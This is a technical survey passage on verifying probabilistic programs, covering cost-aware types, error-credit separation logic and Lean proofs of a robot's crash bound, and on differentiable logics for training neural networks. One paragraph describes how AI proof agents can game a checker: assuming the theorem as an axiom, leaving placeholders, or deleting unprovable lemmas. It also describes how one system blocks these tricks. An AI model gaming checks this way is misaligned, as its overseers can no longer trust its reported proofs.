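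Rajani and colleagues' type system allows only discrete distributions with finitely many outcomes in its types, so a modeller would have to round off normally distributed sensor noise. They suggest that couplings might one day connect continuous distributions at run time with discrete ones in types.

The soundness theorem covers only programs that stop on every possible branch, including branches of probability zero. Suppose the robot queries a sensor until it gets a reading, and each query succeeds half the time. The average number of queries is 2, but an endless run of failures is possible, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this program. The 100-step journey always ends, so it meets the theorem's condition.

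A sound bound can also be uninformative. Rajani and colleagues' other large example is EXP3, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The loss per round is at most 1, so the total over 100 rounds is at most 100, but with 4 options and a learning rate of 0.5, the bound they prove is about 171. Their bound exceeds the number of rounds for every choice of settings because they assign more than 1 unit of potential to each remaining round, which is enough to cover the worst possible loss without any analysis of the algorithm.

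Nobody had implemented pλ-amor when the paper appeared. The typing derivations were done by hand, and no proof checker had verified them.

### Bounds that a program finds by itself

In *Raising Expectations*, Wang, Kahn and Hoffmann (2020) took the opposite approach and gave up some expressive power for automation. Their tool, pRaML, extends Resource Aware ML, a language that infers costs. The programmer writes an ordinary program with ticks and coin tosses. The tool gives each type a potential with unknown coefficients and collects the inequalities that the typing rules require. These inequalities are linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest coefficients that satisfy them.

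In pRaML a probability can carry potential. If p is the chance of heads, a value p can store q₁ · p + q₂ · (1 − p) units, so that q₁ is available after heads and q₂ after tails. Suppose the robot's journey is a list of risks, one per step, and heads means a crash that costs 1. The rules then require q₁ to be at least 1 and allow q₂ to be 0, so the solver's bound is the sum of the risks, which is in effect the union bound. For 99 slow steps at 0.0001 and one fast step at 0.0003, the bound is 0.0102 and the exact value is 0.01015.

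In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a program works through a list of probabilities at a cost of 1 per entry. After reading an entry p, it adds two new entries, 0.2 and 0.4, to the list with probability p. pRaML infers that an entry p costs 1 + 5p on average. This is right because the new entries cost 2 and 3 on average, and 1 + p · (2 + 3) = 1 + 5p.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee also covers programs that might run forever, so the bound of 2 holds for the repeated sensor query. But pRaML's bounds are polynomials, so it cannot express the logarithm in the weighted majority proof. It also cannot express potentials that depend on values such as the experts' weights. In *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell*, the types of tick and coin determine how costs compose, and all distributions are finite, so every average is a finite sum that an automatic solver can handle.

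Wang and colleagues also use pRaML to estimate the average cost of programs that contain no randomness. They run the program on small sample inputs, record how often each condition is true, replace each condition with a coin toss that comes up true at that rate, and infer a bound on the new program's expected cost. The robot's miss rate of 0.001 similarly replaces a neural network with a coin toss.

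### Work since 2024

*Postdoc position at University of Kent* (Rajani, 2024), a job advertisement from September 2024, lists categorical models of graded types, machine-checked proofs and applications to the theory of machine learning among the tasks of an ARIA-funded project at Kent. The project's first result on cost is a paper by Binder and colleagues, including Corfield, Orchard and Rajani. They return to λ-amor, without randomness, and ask what any mathematical model of cost and potential has to look like.

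Their answer is that cost and potential are adjoint. Roughly, turning a value that carries κ units of potential into a B is the same as turning the bare value into a B at cost κ. This generalizes the exchange between a cost and a budget in pλ-amor. The analysis also led them to break "release" into simpler operations. One uses κ units of stored potential to cover a computation of cost κ. Another splits a cost into two parts, so that potential can cover one of them.

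Binder and colleagues allow any costs that can be added and compared, provided that addition preserves the order and 0 is the least cost. Probabilities meet these conditions if their sums are capped at 1, so the costs can represent union bounds, although the language has no randomness. They checked in Lean that the original model of λ-amor fits this scheme. The language also lacks recursion and freely copyable values, which they plan to add. They developed the model partly so that it could be extended to random programs.

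As of June 2026, Rajani's publication list included no successor to pλ-amor. Rajani and Orchard had meanwhile worked together on graded types that control where secret data may flow. ARIA still listed the Kent project as active in August 2026.

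## Dependent types, error budgets and machine-checked proofs

In a graded monad, each bound is a number, and fixed rules determine how bounds combine. The type M 0.01 State fits a journey of 100 steps, but a journey of 200 steps needs a different type. A dependent type can contain any mathematical expression, so one type can give a bound for journeys of every length, and the programmer can prove that bound by any valid argument.

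In Lean, the robot's crash probability and its bound look like this:

```
def crash : Nat → Rat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => 1/10000 + 9999/10000 * crash n

theorem crash_le : ∀ n : Nat, crash n ≤ n * (1/10000)
```

Rat is the type of fractions, and crash n is the probability of a crash within n steps, by the same backward calculation that a PCTL checker uses. The last line gives a name and, after the colon, a type. A proof is a program of that type, which takes any n and returns evidence that crash n is at most n · 0.0001. For 0, it returns evidence that 0 ≤ 0. For n + 1, it calls itself on n and extends the result:

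```
crash (n + 1) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 · crash n
              ≤ 0.0001 + 0.9999 · n · 0.0001
              ≤ (n + 1) · 0.0001
```

Applying the program to 100 gives a proof that the robot meets its requirement. A proof by induction is a recursive function. If a function could call itself on the same n forever, it could be given any type, including the false statement 1 ≤ 0. Lean therefore accepts a recursive proof only if the recursion provably stops.

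The controller itself can carry the bound:

```
journey : (n : Nat) → Start → { d : Dist State // d crashed ≤ n * (1/10000) }
```

Start contains the states in which the robot has not crashed, and Dist State is the type of distributions over states. The braces describe pairs of a distribution d and a proof that d gives "crashed" a probability of at most n · 0.0001. A programmer can use the exact value, 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, as the bound instead, and the induction is just as short. Either way, Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the finished proof against the theorem.

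### Leaving the proof to a solver

A refinement type, such as {r : Real | r ≤ 1}, also attaches a condition to a type, but an automatic solver proves that the condition holds, as in Liquid Haskell.

*Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System* (Kura and Unno, 2024) applies dependent refinement types to probabilistic programs. One example tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and counts the tails. The expected count c satisfies c = ½ · (1 + c) + ½ · 0. Applying this equation repeatedly, starting from 0, gives ½, ¾ and so on, with limit 1. The programmer writes only the function's type, whose result is {r | r ≤ 1}, and the tool finds the intermediate conditions.

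The usual rule for recursive functions would also derive r < 1, which is true of every approximation but false of the limit. The same error can arise with the crash probability of a robot that never parks. Kura and Unno therefore allow a condition on a recursive result only if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for every term of a rising sequence, also holds for the limit. The condition r ≤ 1 meets both requirements, but r < 1 and r = 1 do not, so the tool verifies upper bounds and not exact values. An upper bound is enough to show that harm stays within a limit, but showing that a robot reaches the loading dock with probability at least 0.99 requires a lower bound.

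The tool solved 11 of 14 benchmarks, some with continuous distributions. In *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026) verify simpler programs, which cannot pass functions as arguments, and reduce the number of cases a solver has to consider. That number can double with every condition in a loop. They merge cases that lead to the same result and use a solver to delete impossible ones, which in one example shrank a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. This let them verify a network protocol with 25 participants, up from an earlier limit of 5.

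These tools are convenient, but their users have to trust the type checker and the solver, which are large programs, whereas a Lean user has to trust only the kernel.

### A budget for failure

Earlier logics for programs that may fail attached the error bound to the whole judgement, "this program meets its specification except with probability ε", and added the bounds when programs ran in sequence. *Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the bound as a resource, called error credits, that a proof can use up. Its logic, Eris, is a separation logic, in which statements describe resources such as memory cells, and P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold of separate resources. A specification {P} e {Q} means that if P holds before program e runs, Q holds of its result. ↯(ε) stands for ε error credits.

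```
↯(ε₁ + ε₂)  is equivalent to  ↯(ε₁) ∗ ↯(ε₂)
↯(ε₁)       implies           ↯(ε₂)           if ε₂ < ε₁
↯(1)        implies           False

{ ↯(ε) }  rand N  { n. ↯(E(n)) }     if ε = (E(0) + … + E(N)) / (N + 1)
```

The program rand N draws a whole number from 0 to N, all equally likely. The last rule lets the proof choose a different number of credits E(n) for each outcome n, provided that the average equals the ε it had before. An average below ε is also allowed, because credits can be thrown away. An outcome that receives a full credit needs no further proof, because a full credit implies False, from which anything follows. This is sound because every program fails with probability at most 1. Aguirre and colleagues prove that if {↯(ε)} e {φ} is derivable, then the probability that e returns a result violating φ is at most ε, and so is the probability that it gets stuck on an undefined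 operation.

Let the robot's step be rand 9999, with a crash if the result is 0. Before a step with k steps left, the proof holds k · 0.0001 credits. It gives 1 credit to the outcome 0 and (k − 1) · 0.0001 to each of the other 9,999. The average is

```
0.0001 + 0.9999 · (k − 1) · 0.0001  ≤  k · 0.0001
```

as required. The crash outcome needs no further argument, and every other outcome has enough credits for the remaining k − 1 steps. By induction, 100 steps need a budget of 0.01. This proof throws away a small surplus at every step. If it hands the surplus to the surviving outcomes instead, about 0.00005 credits are left at the end, and a budget of 0.00995, the exact crash probability, would have been enough.

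In this model, a step in which the robot stands still cannot cause a crash, so the proof keeps all its credits whatever the outcome. If the robot waits for 40 of its 100 steps, 0.006 credits are enough. Suppose instead that a coin toss determines whether the aisle is blocked, and a blocked robot waits for the entire journey. One outcome needs no credits and the other needs 0.01, so the proof can start with their average, 0.005. The simple graded monad would require the larger amount, 0.01.

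Credits are ordinary statements, so they can appear wherever a statement can. Aguirre and colleagues add credits to the requirements of a program e in the standard specification of a function that applies e to each element of a list. This gives them a version with error bounds without verifying the function again. A dispatcher that sends out ten robots with different risks would need the sum of their error budgets.

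A proof can also store credits in a data structure, much as λ-amor stores potential. For example, suppose a hash function gives each new key a random number, and the specification requires that no two keys get the same one. With a billion possible numbers, the first key needs no credits and the thousandth needs about a millionth of a credit. If each of the thousand keys instead supplies the same amount, about 5 · 10⁻⁷ credits, the structure can save the surplus from the early keys for the later ones, and users of the function needn't know how many keys came before.

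### The "later" modality

The journey ends after 100 steps, so induction on the number of steps left works. For a program that may run forever, Eris uses a modality written ▷ and read "later". ▷P means, roughly, that P holds once the program has taken another step. A proof of P may assume ▷P.

If the rule allowed P itself to be assumed when proving P, it would prove everything. The ▷ modality prevents this. Iris, the framework on which Eris is built, gives every statement a truth value for each number of remaining steps. ▷P is automatically true with 0 steps left, and it is true with n + 1 steps left if P is true with n left. So if ▷P implies P, then P is true with 0 steps left, therefore with 1, and so on for every number. This lets someone verifying a recursive function assume its specification for the recursive calls, since the program must take a step to reach one.

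Suppose the robot drives for ever but keeps slowing down, so that its risk of crashing is 0.005 in the first step and halves with each later step. We model a crash as an undefined operation, which leaves the program stuck. We start the proof with 0.01 credits, use half of the remaining credits in each step and pass the rest to the recursive call, whose specification we may assume. This shows that the probability of the robot ever crashing is at most 0.01, without fixing the number of steps in advance.

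A limitation of Eris is that a program that runs forever without getting stuck meets any specification, because it never returns a wrong result. Aguirre and colleagues give an example that returns "true" with probability 5/8, returns "false" with probability 1/4, and runs forever with probability 1/8. In Eris, 1/4 of a credit is enough to prove that the result is "true". In their version for total correctness, which also requires the program to stop, the proof needs 3/8.

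The total version removes ▷ from the definition of a specification, and so loses the rule for recursion. Proofs can instead handle recursion by letting credits grow. For example, a robot queries a sensor until it gets a reading, and each query succeeds with probability one half. pλ-amor's soundness theorem excluded this program. The proof starts with 0.001 credits. It needs none if the query succeeds, so it can have 0.002 if the query fails. The credits double with each failure, so after ten failures in a row the proof holds more than 1 credit and is finished. The robot therefore fails to get a reading with probability at most 0.001. The same argument works for any positive starting amount, so the probability of querying forever is 0.

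Bacci and Møgelberg (2025), in *Induction and Recursion Principles in a Higher-Order Quantitative Logic for Probability*, guard recursion with a probability instead of a step. Statements in their logic have values from 0 (true) to 1 (false), and the value of "x = y" is the distance between x and y. If φ follows from p · φ for some p below 1, then φ holds, because a value v with v ≤ p · v must be 0.

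With extra assumptions, the same principle gives numerical bounds. Suppose two robots never park, crash with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0002 per step, and share their random draws as far as possible. In each step, both crash with probability 0.0001, only the riskier one crashes with probability 0.0001, and with probability 0.9998 both drive on and the comparison starts again. Their distance d satisfies d ≤ 0.0001 + 0.9998 · d, so d ≤ 0.5. Bacci and Møgelberg use such arguments to bound distances between Markov processes and to prove that a learning algorithm and a random walk converge. Their logic also has an induction rule for distributions. To prove a statement for all distributions, it is enough to prove it for those with a single outcome and for mixtures, provided that the statement changes only gradually with the distribution.

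### What these logics have verified

*Tachis* (Haselwarter, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses credits for expected cost, so a proof can own more than one credit. A program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, at a cost of 1 per call, needs 2 credits. One covers the call, and the proof turns the other into 0 credits on heads and 2 on tails, which is what the next call needs. Haselwarter, Li and colleagues used Tachis to verify the expected cost of randomised quicksort, a hash table, a kind of heap and a program that merges sorted lists. The cost can also be the amount of randomness a program consumes.

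Tachis and Eris both rest on Iris and on proofs in the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq. Handwritten proofs about probabilistic languages, such as those for pλ-amor, can contain errors. Toro, Olmedo and Ye (2026), in *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus*, translated their own 2023 paper into Lean. The types in that paper give the probability of each kind of outcome, for example that a web service answers 90 percent of the time. They found that several of the paper's results did not hold as stated, and had to change the type system and weaken two theorems.

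Logics related to Eris from 2025 and 2026 cover concurrent programs and, in *Elton* (2026), programs that face an adversary. The most useful one for the robot is the one that handles continuous distributions, because sensor noise is usually modelled with a normal distribution. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Iris rebuilt in Lean, which can use Mathlib, Lean's library of about 2.5 million lines of mathematics. A team of AI agents translated the total version of Eris into Lean within a few days, and the researchers then replaced its sums with integrals.

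They used the new logic to verify a program that draws exactly from a normal distribution, including that it stops with probability 1. They also derived four bounds on how often a draw lies far from the mean. The derivations took under 300 lines because Mathlib already contained most of the probability theory. For an error of more than four standard deviations, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 0.2 and Chernoff's gives 0.0003. Someone verifying the robot could choose whichever bound suits the error budget.

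### What AI has done to the cost of proof

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report that a single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. They gave whole lemmas to a general coding agent, which wrote a proof, received the checker's error message and tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library. Earlier automatic systems proved 12 to 48 percent of mostly easier Coq theorems.

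Human proofs of those lemmas are public, so a development that nobody had formalised before is a harder test. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes one such development, of about 2.8 million lines of Lean. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, characterises the three-dimensional sphere, and Mathlib lacked much of the geometry the proof needs. The main phase took just over two weeks. AI subscriptions and servers cost about $25,000, excluding pay for the engineers and mathematicians, who had been preparing since May. Their first attempt went slowly, and they restarted in September with a plan of about 90 intermediate theorems, each with a fixed Lean statement.

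Smaller projects show the same change. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that a proof of about 2,000 lines in Isabelle, another proof assistant, took about $140 of AI use. In about four months, publicly available AI models wrote almost all of the 768,000 lines of Lean in *Ripple* (2026), a library about computing with chemical reactions. For proofs that rely on a solver, *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 tasks from verified Rust projects, of which the best AI agent solved over 80 percent.

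This affects the choice of specification language. Refinement types and tools such as pRaML limit what can be expressed so that an algorithm can find the proofs. That limit was worth accepting when a proof in Coq or Lean took a specialist weeks, but the argument for it is now weaker. Automatic solvers are still quicker for routine conditions, and they can be rerun without extra work after a small change to the program.

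### What still needs trust

The kernel may itself contain a bug. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their proof with a second, independently written kernel, Nanoda. This takes little extra work, since the second kernel only has to check the proof, not find it.

A more practical concern is that every proof assistant lets users assume statements without proof, as axioms, so an AI agent can make any theorem pass by assuming the theorem itself. It can also leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or delete a lemma that it cannot prove. Kan and colleagues' system blocks all three before a proof counts as complete. Sometimes the extra axioms are deliberate. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes AI-written Lean proofs for seven research papers, and the proofs for five of them need axioms beyond Lean's own, which a reader also has to check.

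The Lean kernel checks that a proof fits the theorem as written, but it does not check that the theorem expresses what people meant. That requires comparing a formal text with an informal one. *AIProver* (2026) points out that no algorithm can decide in general whether the two match, so a judge has to.

The robot's theorem can go wrong in several ways. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 1/10000 is 0 if its type is Nat instead of Rat. If an engineer defined the risk per step that way, the robot in the model would never crash, and the kernel would accept a proof that it meets any risk bound. Division by zero gives 0 in Mathlib, so if a modelling mistake made a miss impossible, the probability of a crash given a miss would be 0 and satisfy every limit.

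Zhang and colleagues had mathematicians review each intermediate statement twice. The reviewers first compared the text with the mathematical sources, then inspected the version in which Lean fills in everything the author left implicit. The second review would reveal the wrong type of division. *Beyond the Library* uses AI agents to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original paper. This is faster but relies on another fallible translation.

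Eris makes this review easier because its main theorem turns a finished proof into a plain statement about the probability that a program fails. A reader can ignore credits and ▷, which are used only in the proof, and review just the program (with its assumed crash risk of 1 in 10,000 per step), the bound, and the definition of how programs run, including that rand 9999 draws each of its 10,000 numbers with equal probability.

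## Logics with numerical truth values

A differentiable logic translates a formula into a function whose value improves as a neural network comes closer to satisfying the formula. This makes the formula usable in training by gradient descent, which computes how a number called the loss responds to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A formula that is only true or false gives no such direction, because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes its truth value. A proof checker, which only accepts or rejects a proof, is of little help during training for the same reason.

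*DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first of these logics designed for neural networks. It uses the translated formula to train a network, by changing the weights until the network satisfies the formula, and to search for inputs with a desired property. In a number of its queries, the search took seconds even for a large image classifier. Fuzzy logics, which go back about a century to Jan Łukasiewicz, give statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and machine learning researchers have adopted several of them for the same purpose.

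### One formula under two logics

Suppose a network f maps one number to another, and the requirement is "if the input is within 0.1 of x, the output is at most 5". For an input z, let d = |z − x| and y = f(z).

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives DL2's rules. A value of 0 means true, and larger values are worse:

```
a ≤ b       max(a − b, 0)
A and B     A + B
A or B      A · B
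```

DL2 has no rule for "not". *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) traces this to the range of values, which runs from 0 to infinity. All true statements have the value 0, so no function of that value could tell how badly their negations fail. The translator instead turns "not (a ≤ b)" into "b < a", and "if A then B" into "not A, or B". The requirement becomes

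```
loss = max(0.1 − d, 0) · max(y − 5, 0)
```

If d is exactly 0.1, the rule for strict inequalities adds a positive constant to the first factor, so that a violation there still counts.

A fuzzy logic first needs a degree of truth for each comparison. For positive numbers, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) gives a ≤ b the value 1 if it holds and 1 − (a − b)/(a + b) if it doesn't. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "if A then B" has the value min(1 − A + B, 1). With d = 0.05 and y = 7, the premise has the value 1 and the conclusion has the value 1 − 2/12, so the formula is true to degree about 0.83.

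| Distance d | Output y | Does the formula hold? | Łukasiewicz truth value | DL2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 7 | no | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 0.099 | 7 | no | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 5.05 | no | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.11 | 7 | yes | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | yes | 1 | 0 |

The two logics rank violations differently. In Łukasiewicz's logic, an output of 7 at distance 0.099 from x is much worse than an output of 5.05 at x itself, but in DL2 it is less severe. DL2 multiplies the excess by the distance to the edge of the region, so the training signal weakens towards the edge, where violations are often easiest to find.

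They also disagree at d = 0.11, where the input is outside the region and the requirement holds whatever the output. DL2 gives 0, but the fuzzy value is 0.88, because "within 0.1" is still nearly true. Some designers might want this, since an output that jumps to 7 just outside the region is worrying, but the formula doesn't require it. Affeldt and colleagues also define a different implication for DL2, whose loss is the amount by which the conclusion's loss exceeds the premise's. At d = 0.11 that gives 1.99, so the disagreement depends as much on the rule chosen for "if" as on the logic.

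### What a user of Vehicle writes

Vehicle is a language for specifications of this kind. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, include a complete specification in it for a digit classifier. In the same notation, the requirement above looks roughly like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@parameter
x : Real

near : Tensor Real [1] -> Bool
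near z = -0.1 <= z ! 0 - x <= 0.1

@property
bounded : Bool
bounded = forall z . near z => f z ! 0 <= 5
```

The exclamation mark selects an entry from a list or table of numbers. Vehicle's dependent types include sizes, so a 28-by-28 image has type Tensor Real [28, 28], and a label for one of ten classes has type Index 10.

Vehicle compiles this text into a loss function for training, queries for a network verifier such as Marabou, and code for a proof assistant. The verifier searches for an input near x with an output above 5 and can prove that there is none. In the proof assistant, the property can serve as a lemma in a proof about a larger system, such as a robot with its brake. Engineers train, verify, and retrain if verification fails. Because all three outputs come from one source, engineers cannot accidentally train for one property and verify another.

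The user can also choose the differentiable logic or define a new one in the same file. In Capucci and colleagues' example, the definition takes about twenty lines, which give the values for "true" and "false" and the functions for "and", "or" and the comparisons. The formula concerns lists of numbers, and whether those numbers represent an obstacle is a separate problem.

### A value for "for all inputs"

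The loss for "forall z" is the largest loss over the region, which a program has to search for. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, returning it to the region whenever a step leaves it. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the worst point found. Since the search covers only the region, the formula does not need the premise "within 0.1 of x".

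The search can miss the worst point, so its result may understate the loss. How often this happens depends on the logic, because the logic defines the function that the search climbs. Suppose f(z) = 4 + 12(z − x). At the right-hand edge of the region the output is 5.2, which breaks the rule that the output must not exceed 5. DL2's loss, max(y − 5, 0), is 0 wherever the output is below 5, so a search starting there has no slope to follow. Only the last 0.017 of a region 0.2 wide has a positive loss, so a random start finds the violation about 8 percent of the time. A loss of y − 5, which is negative when the rule holds, slopes upwards everywhere, so the search always reaches the edge.

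A zero loss also means different things in different logics. Fischer and colleagues proved that, for a particular input, DL2's loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true. The result does not cover the whole region, and Capucci and colleagues object that in practice a loss is never exactly 0. A small loss cannot take the place of a zero loss, since in the table above an output of 7 has a loss of 0.002.

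In Łukasiewicz's logic, a statement can have degree 1 and still be false. The "or" usually used for training adds the two degrees and caps the sum at 1. If two outputs are both 15, then "the first is at most 5" and "the second is at most 5" each have degree 0.5, so "one or the other is at most 5" has degree 1, although both outputs exceed 5. It is even harder to decide whether a statement with a degree below 1 is true, because fuzzy logics have no agreed threshold between 0 and 1 for counting a statement as true.

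### Which laws of logic survive

In ordinary logic, "A and A" is equivalent to A. Under DL2, "A and A" has twice the loss of A, so writing a requirement twice doubles its weight in training. Gödel's fuzzy logic avoids this by taking the smaller of the two degrees of truth, but then only the less true part affects the result, and the other part gets no training signal until it becomes the less true one. Researchers use the term "shadow-lifting" for an "and" that always responds to both parts.

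Péter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" on the real numbers can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. The proof is short if shadow-lifting means that the result strictly rises with each part. If a ∗ b stands for "a and b", associativity and idempotence give a ∗ (a ∗ b) = (a ∗ a) ∗ b = a ∗ b. Since a ∗ y strictly rises with y, two values of y that give the same result must be equal, so a ∗ b = b. The same argument on the other side gives a ∗ b = a. Hence a = b for any two numbers, a contradiction.

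Every differentiable logic therefore gives something up:

| Logic | "A and A" equals A | Grouping is irrelevant | Both parts get a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product (multiplies degrees) | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |

STL is Varnai and Dimarogonas's own choice, which they built for signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on signals over time.

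*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) expresses these systems in one language with quantifiers and treats each logic as a way of interpreting it. Affeldt and colleagues then rebuilt a version without quantifiers in Rocq, using dependent types. The type of each formula carries four flags, which record whether the chosen logic defines negation, implication and two families of "and" and "or". Negating a compound statement under DL2 is therefore a type error. Likewise, the type of an index into a list of n outputs contains only the numbers below n.

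The work exposed errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs. Ślusarz and colleagues had thought it obvious that their rescaled comparisons for fuzzy logics stay between 0 and 1, so they did not prove it, and it turned out to be false. The published proof that STL is shadow-lifting left out some cases and a necessary use of L'Hôpital's rule, which Affeldt and colleagues generalised and added to a Rocq library. They also gave the first systems of proof rules for DL2 and the limiting case of STL, with machine-checked proofs that the rules are sound.

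### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up only the law that "A and A" equals A, and they control how far it fails. ARIA funded part of the work. Values run from minus infinity to infinity, lower is truer, and a formula counts as true if its value is at most 0. A number p, the hardness, sets how closely the connectives follow ordinary logic:

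```
not a           −a
a and b         (1/p) · log(exp(p·a) + exp(p·b))
a or b          −(1/p) · log(exp(−p·a) + exp(−p·b))
a implies b     b − a
a + b           ordinary addition
```

As p grows, "and" approaches the larger value and "or" the smaller. For the values 2 and 1, "and" gives 2.31 at p = 1 and 2.001 at p = 5. In its gradient, each part has a positive share, and the two shares sum to 1. The worse part, with value 2, gets 73 percent at p = 1 and 99.3 percent at p = 5. "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5.

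Addition is a second "and", used for independent statements. Girard's linear logic, which graded types also come from, has the same two forms of "and". Flinkow and colleagues choose these operations because machine learning already uses them. The usual prediction loss is additive, so it can sensibly be combined with a logical loss on the same scale.

Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula's value at infinite hardness is at most 0 exactly when the formula is true, but they count "a implies b" as true when b is at least as true as a. At d = 0.05 and y = 4.96, the premise of the worked formula has the value −0.05 and the conclusion −0.04, so the implication has the value 0.01 and counts as false, although the input is in the region and the output is below 5. Writing "not a, or b" instead expresses the ordinary "if" and gives −0.04 at infinite hardness. The classification formulas use implication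 to compare two scores, and there it works as intended.

Finite hardness can also change a verdict. At d = 0.05 and y = 7, "not A, or B" has the value 0.05 at infinite hardness, which is correctly false, but −0.08 at p = 1, which is wrongly true. The soft "or" always errs towards true, while the soft "and" errs towards false, by at most (log n)/p for n parts. So if a formula is built only with "and", a soft value of at most 0 at some input guarantees that the formula holds at that input.

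### A loss as the strength of a proof

Capucci and colleagues give every value of the loss a logical meaning, not just 0. In their system each proof has a numerical strength, which the proof rules compute from the strengths of the steps above. A statement's provability is the strength of its strongest proof. The proof that A entails A has strength 1. Proving that "A or A" entails A takes two such proofs, and at hardness p = 1 the rule combines their strengths into 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. At p = 5 the strength is 0.87, and at p = ∞ it is 1.

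The main technical result is cut elimination, a procedure that removes every lemma from a proof without lowering the proof's strength. It follows that "false" has provability 0, and that a program can find a statement's provability by checking finitely many proofs. As p rises, provability approaches its value at infinite hardness. There, a statement has strength at least 1 exactly when it is provable in a version of ordinary linear logic. Another group has formalised the system in Rocq.

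For a network, the axioms are its outputs on one input. Capucci and colleagues prove that exp(−loss) equals the provability of the specification from these axioms. A loss of 2 corresponds to a provability of 0.14, a loss of 0.1 to 0.90 and a loss of −1 to 2.72, so provability rises whenever the loss falls. In earlier results such as DL2's, only a loss of exactly 0 had a meaning.

The theorem covers one input at a time. The theory handles only finite lists of cases, so it does not cover "for all inputs in the region", and the search for a worst input is used as a substitute. Capucci and colleagues also derive a yes-or-no version, in which a specification is satisfied if its provability is above 0. For safety, the useful threshold is 1, because exp(−loss) is positive for any finite loss, so a threshold of 0 would let an output of 7 satisfy "at most 5".

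### Whether training with these losses works

Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers with each logic. They then used an attack to search for small changes to test images that would break the rule. For a random subset of the test images, they also used Marabou to try to prove that no such change exists, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. They trained each network five times from different random starting points, with the same settings for every logic.

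The table gives average percentages for two of the tasks. In the first, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes and shoes), the network must never score a shoe label above the correct label for a piece of clothing, or the reverse. In the second, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the correct digit must keep the highest score. The pixels may change by up to 0.1 in the first task and 0.2 in the second. STL and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) use a hardness of 5.

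| Task | Training | Accuracy | Withstood attack with own loss | Withstood attack with QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and shoes | Data only | 87.4 | | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Digits | Data only | 97.6 | | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
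| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The Gödel row shows most clearly how a developer who trains and tests with the same fuzzy logic could easily conclude that a network is safe when it is not. An attack using the Gödel loss failed on 94.7 percent of the digit images, but Marabou could not verify any of them and found violations for nearly all. An attack using the QLL loss succeeded on almost every image. The network was hardly robust, and the first attack was too weak to show it.

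For networks trained with QLL, the attack results were much closer to the verifier's. On the clothing task, 99.0 percent of images withstood attack and Marabou verified 87.2 percent, with most of the rest undecided. On the digits, Marabou verified 46.0 percent and verified or left undecided 76.0 percent. The true share of robust images lies between these figures, as does the 67.7 percent that withstood attack. At a hardness of 1, the verified share on the clothing task rose to 97.4 percent, with an accuracy of 84.4 percent, possibly because a softer "and" requires a safety margin. If all three kinds of shoe have equal scores, a shirt's score must exceed them by 1.10 at p = 1 but only by 0.22 at p = 5.

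Flinkow and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that QLL did consistently better than every other logic. On a rule with a single comparison and no connectives, QLL and STL have the same loss, and both reached 93.4 percent verified, compared with 24.2 percent for DL2. That gap must come from the range of values, probably because DL2's gradient vanishes once the rule holds. On photographs of dice, where the network must not report two opposite faces at once, the best STL setting reached 82.4 percent and the best QLL setting 82.9, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Every method did poorly on a harder rule, that the network must report exactly one face of each opposite pair, and QLL's 14.7 percent was the best result.

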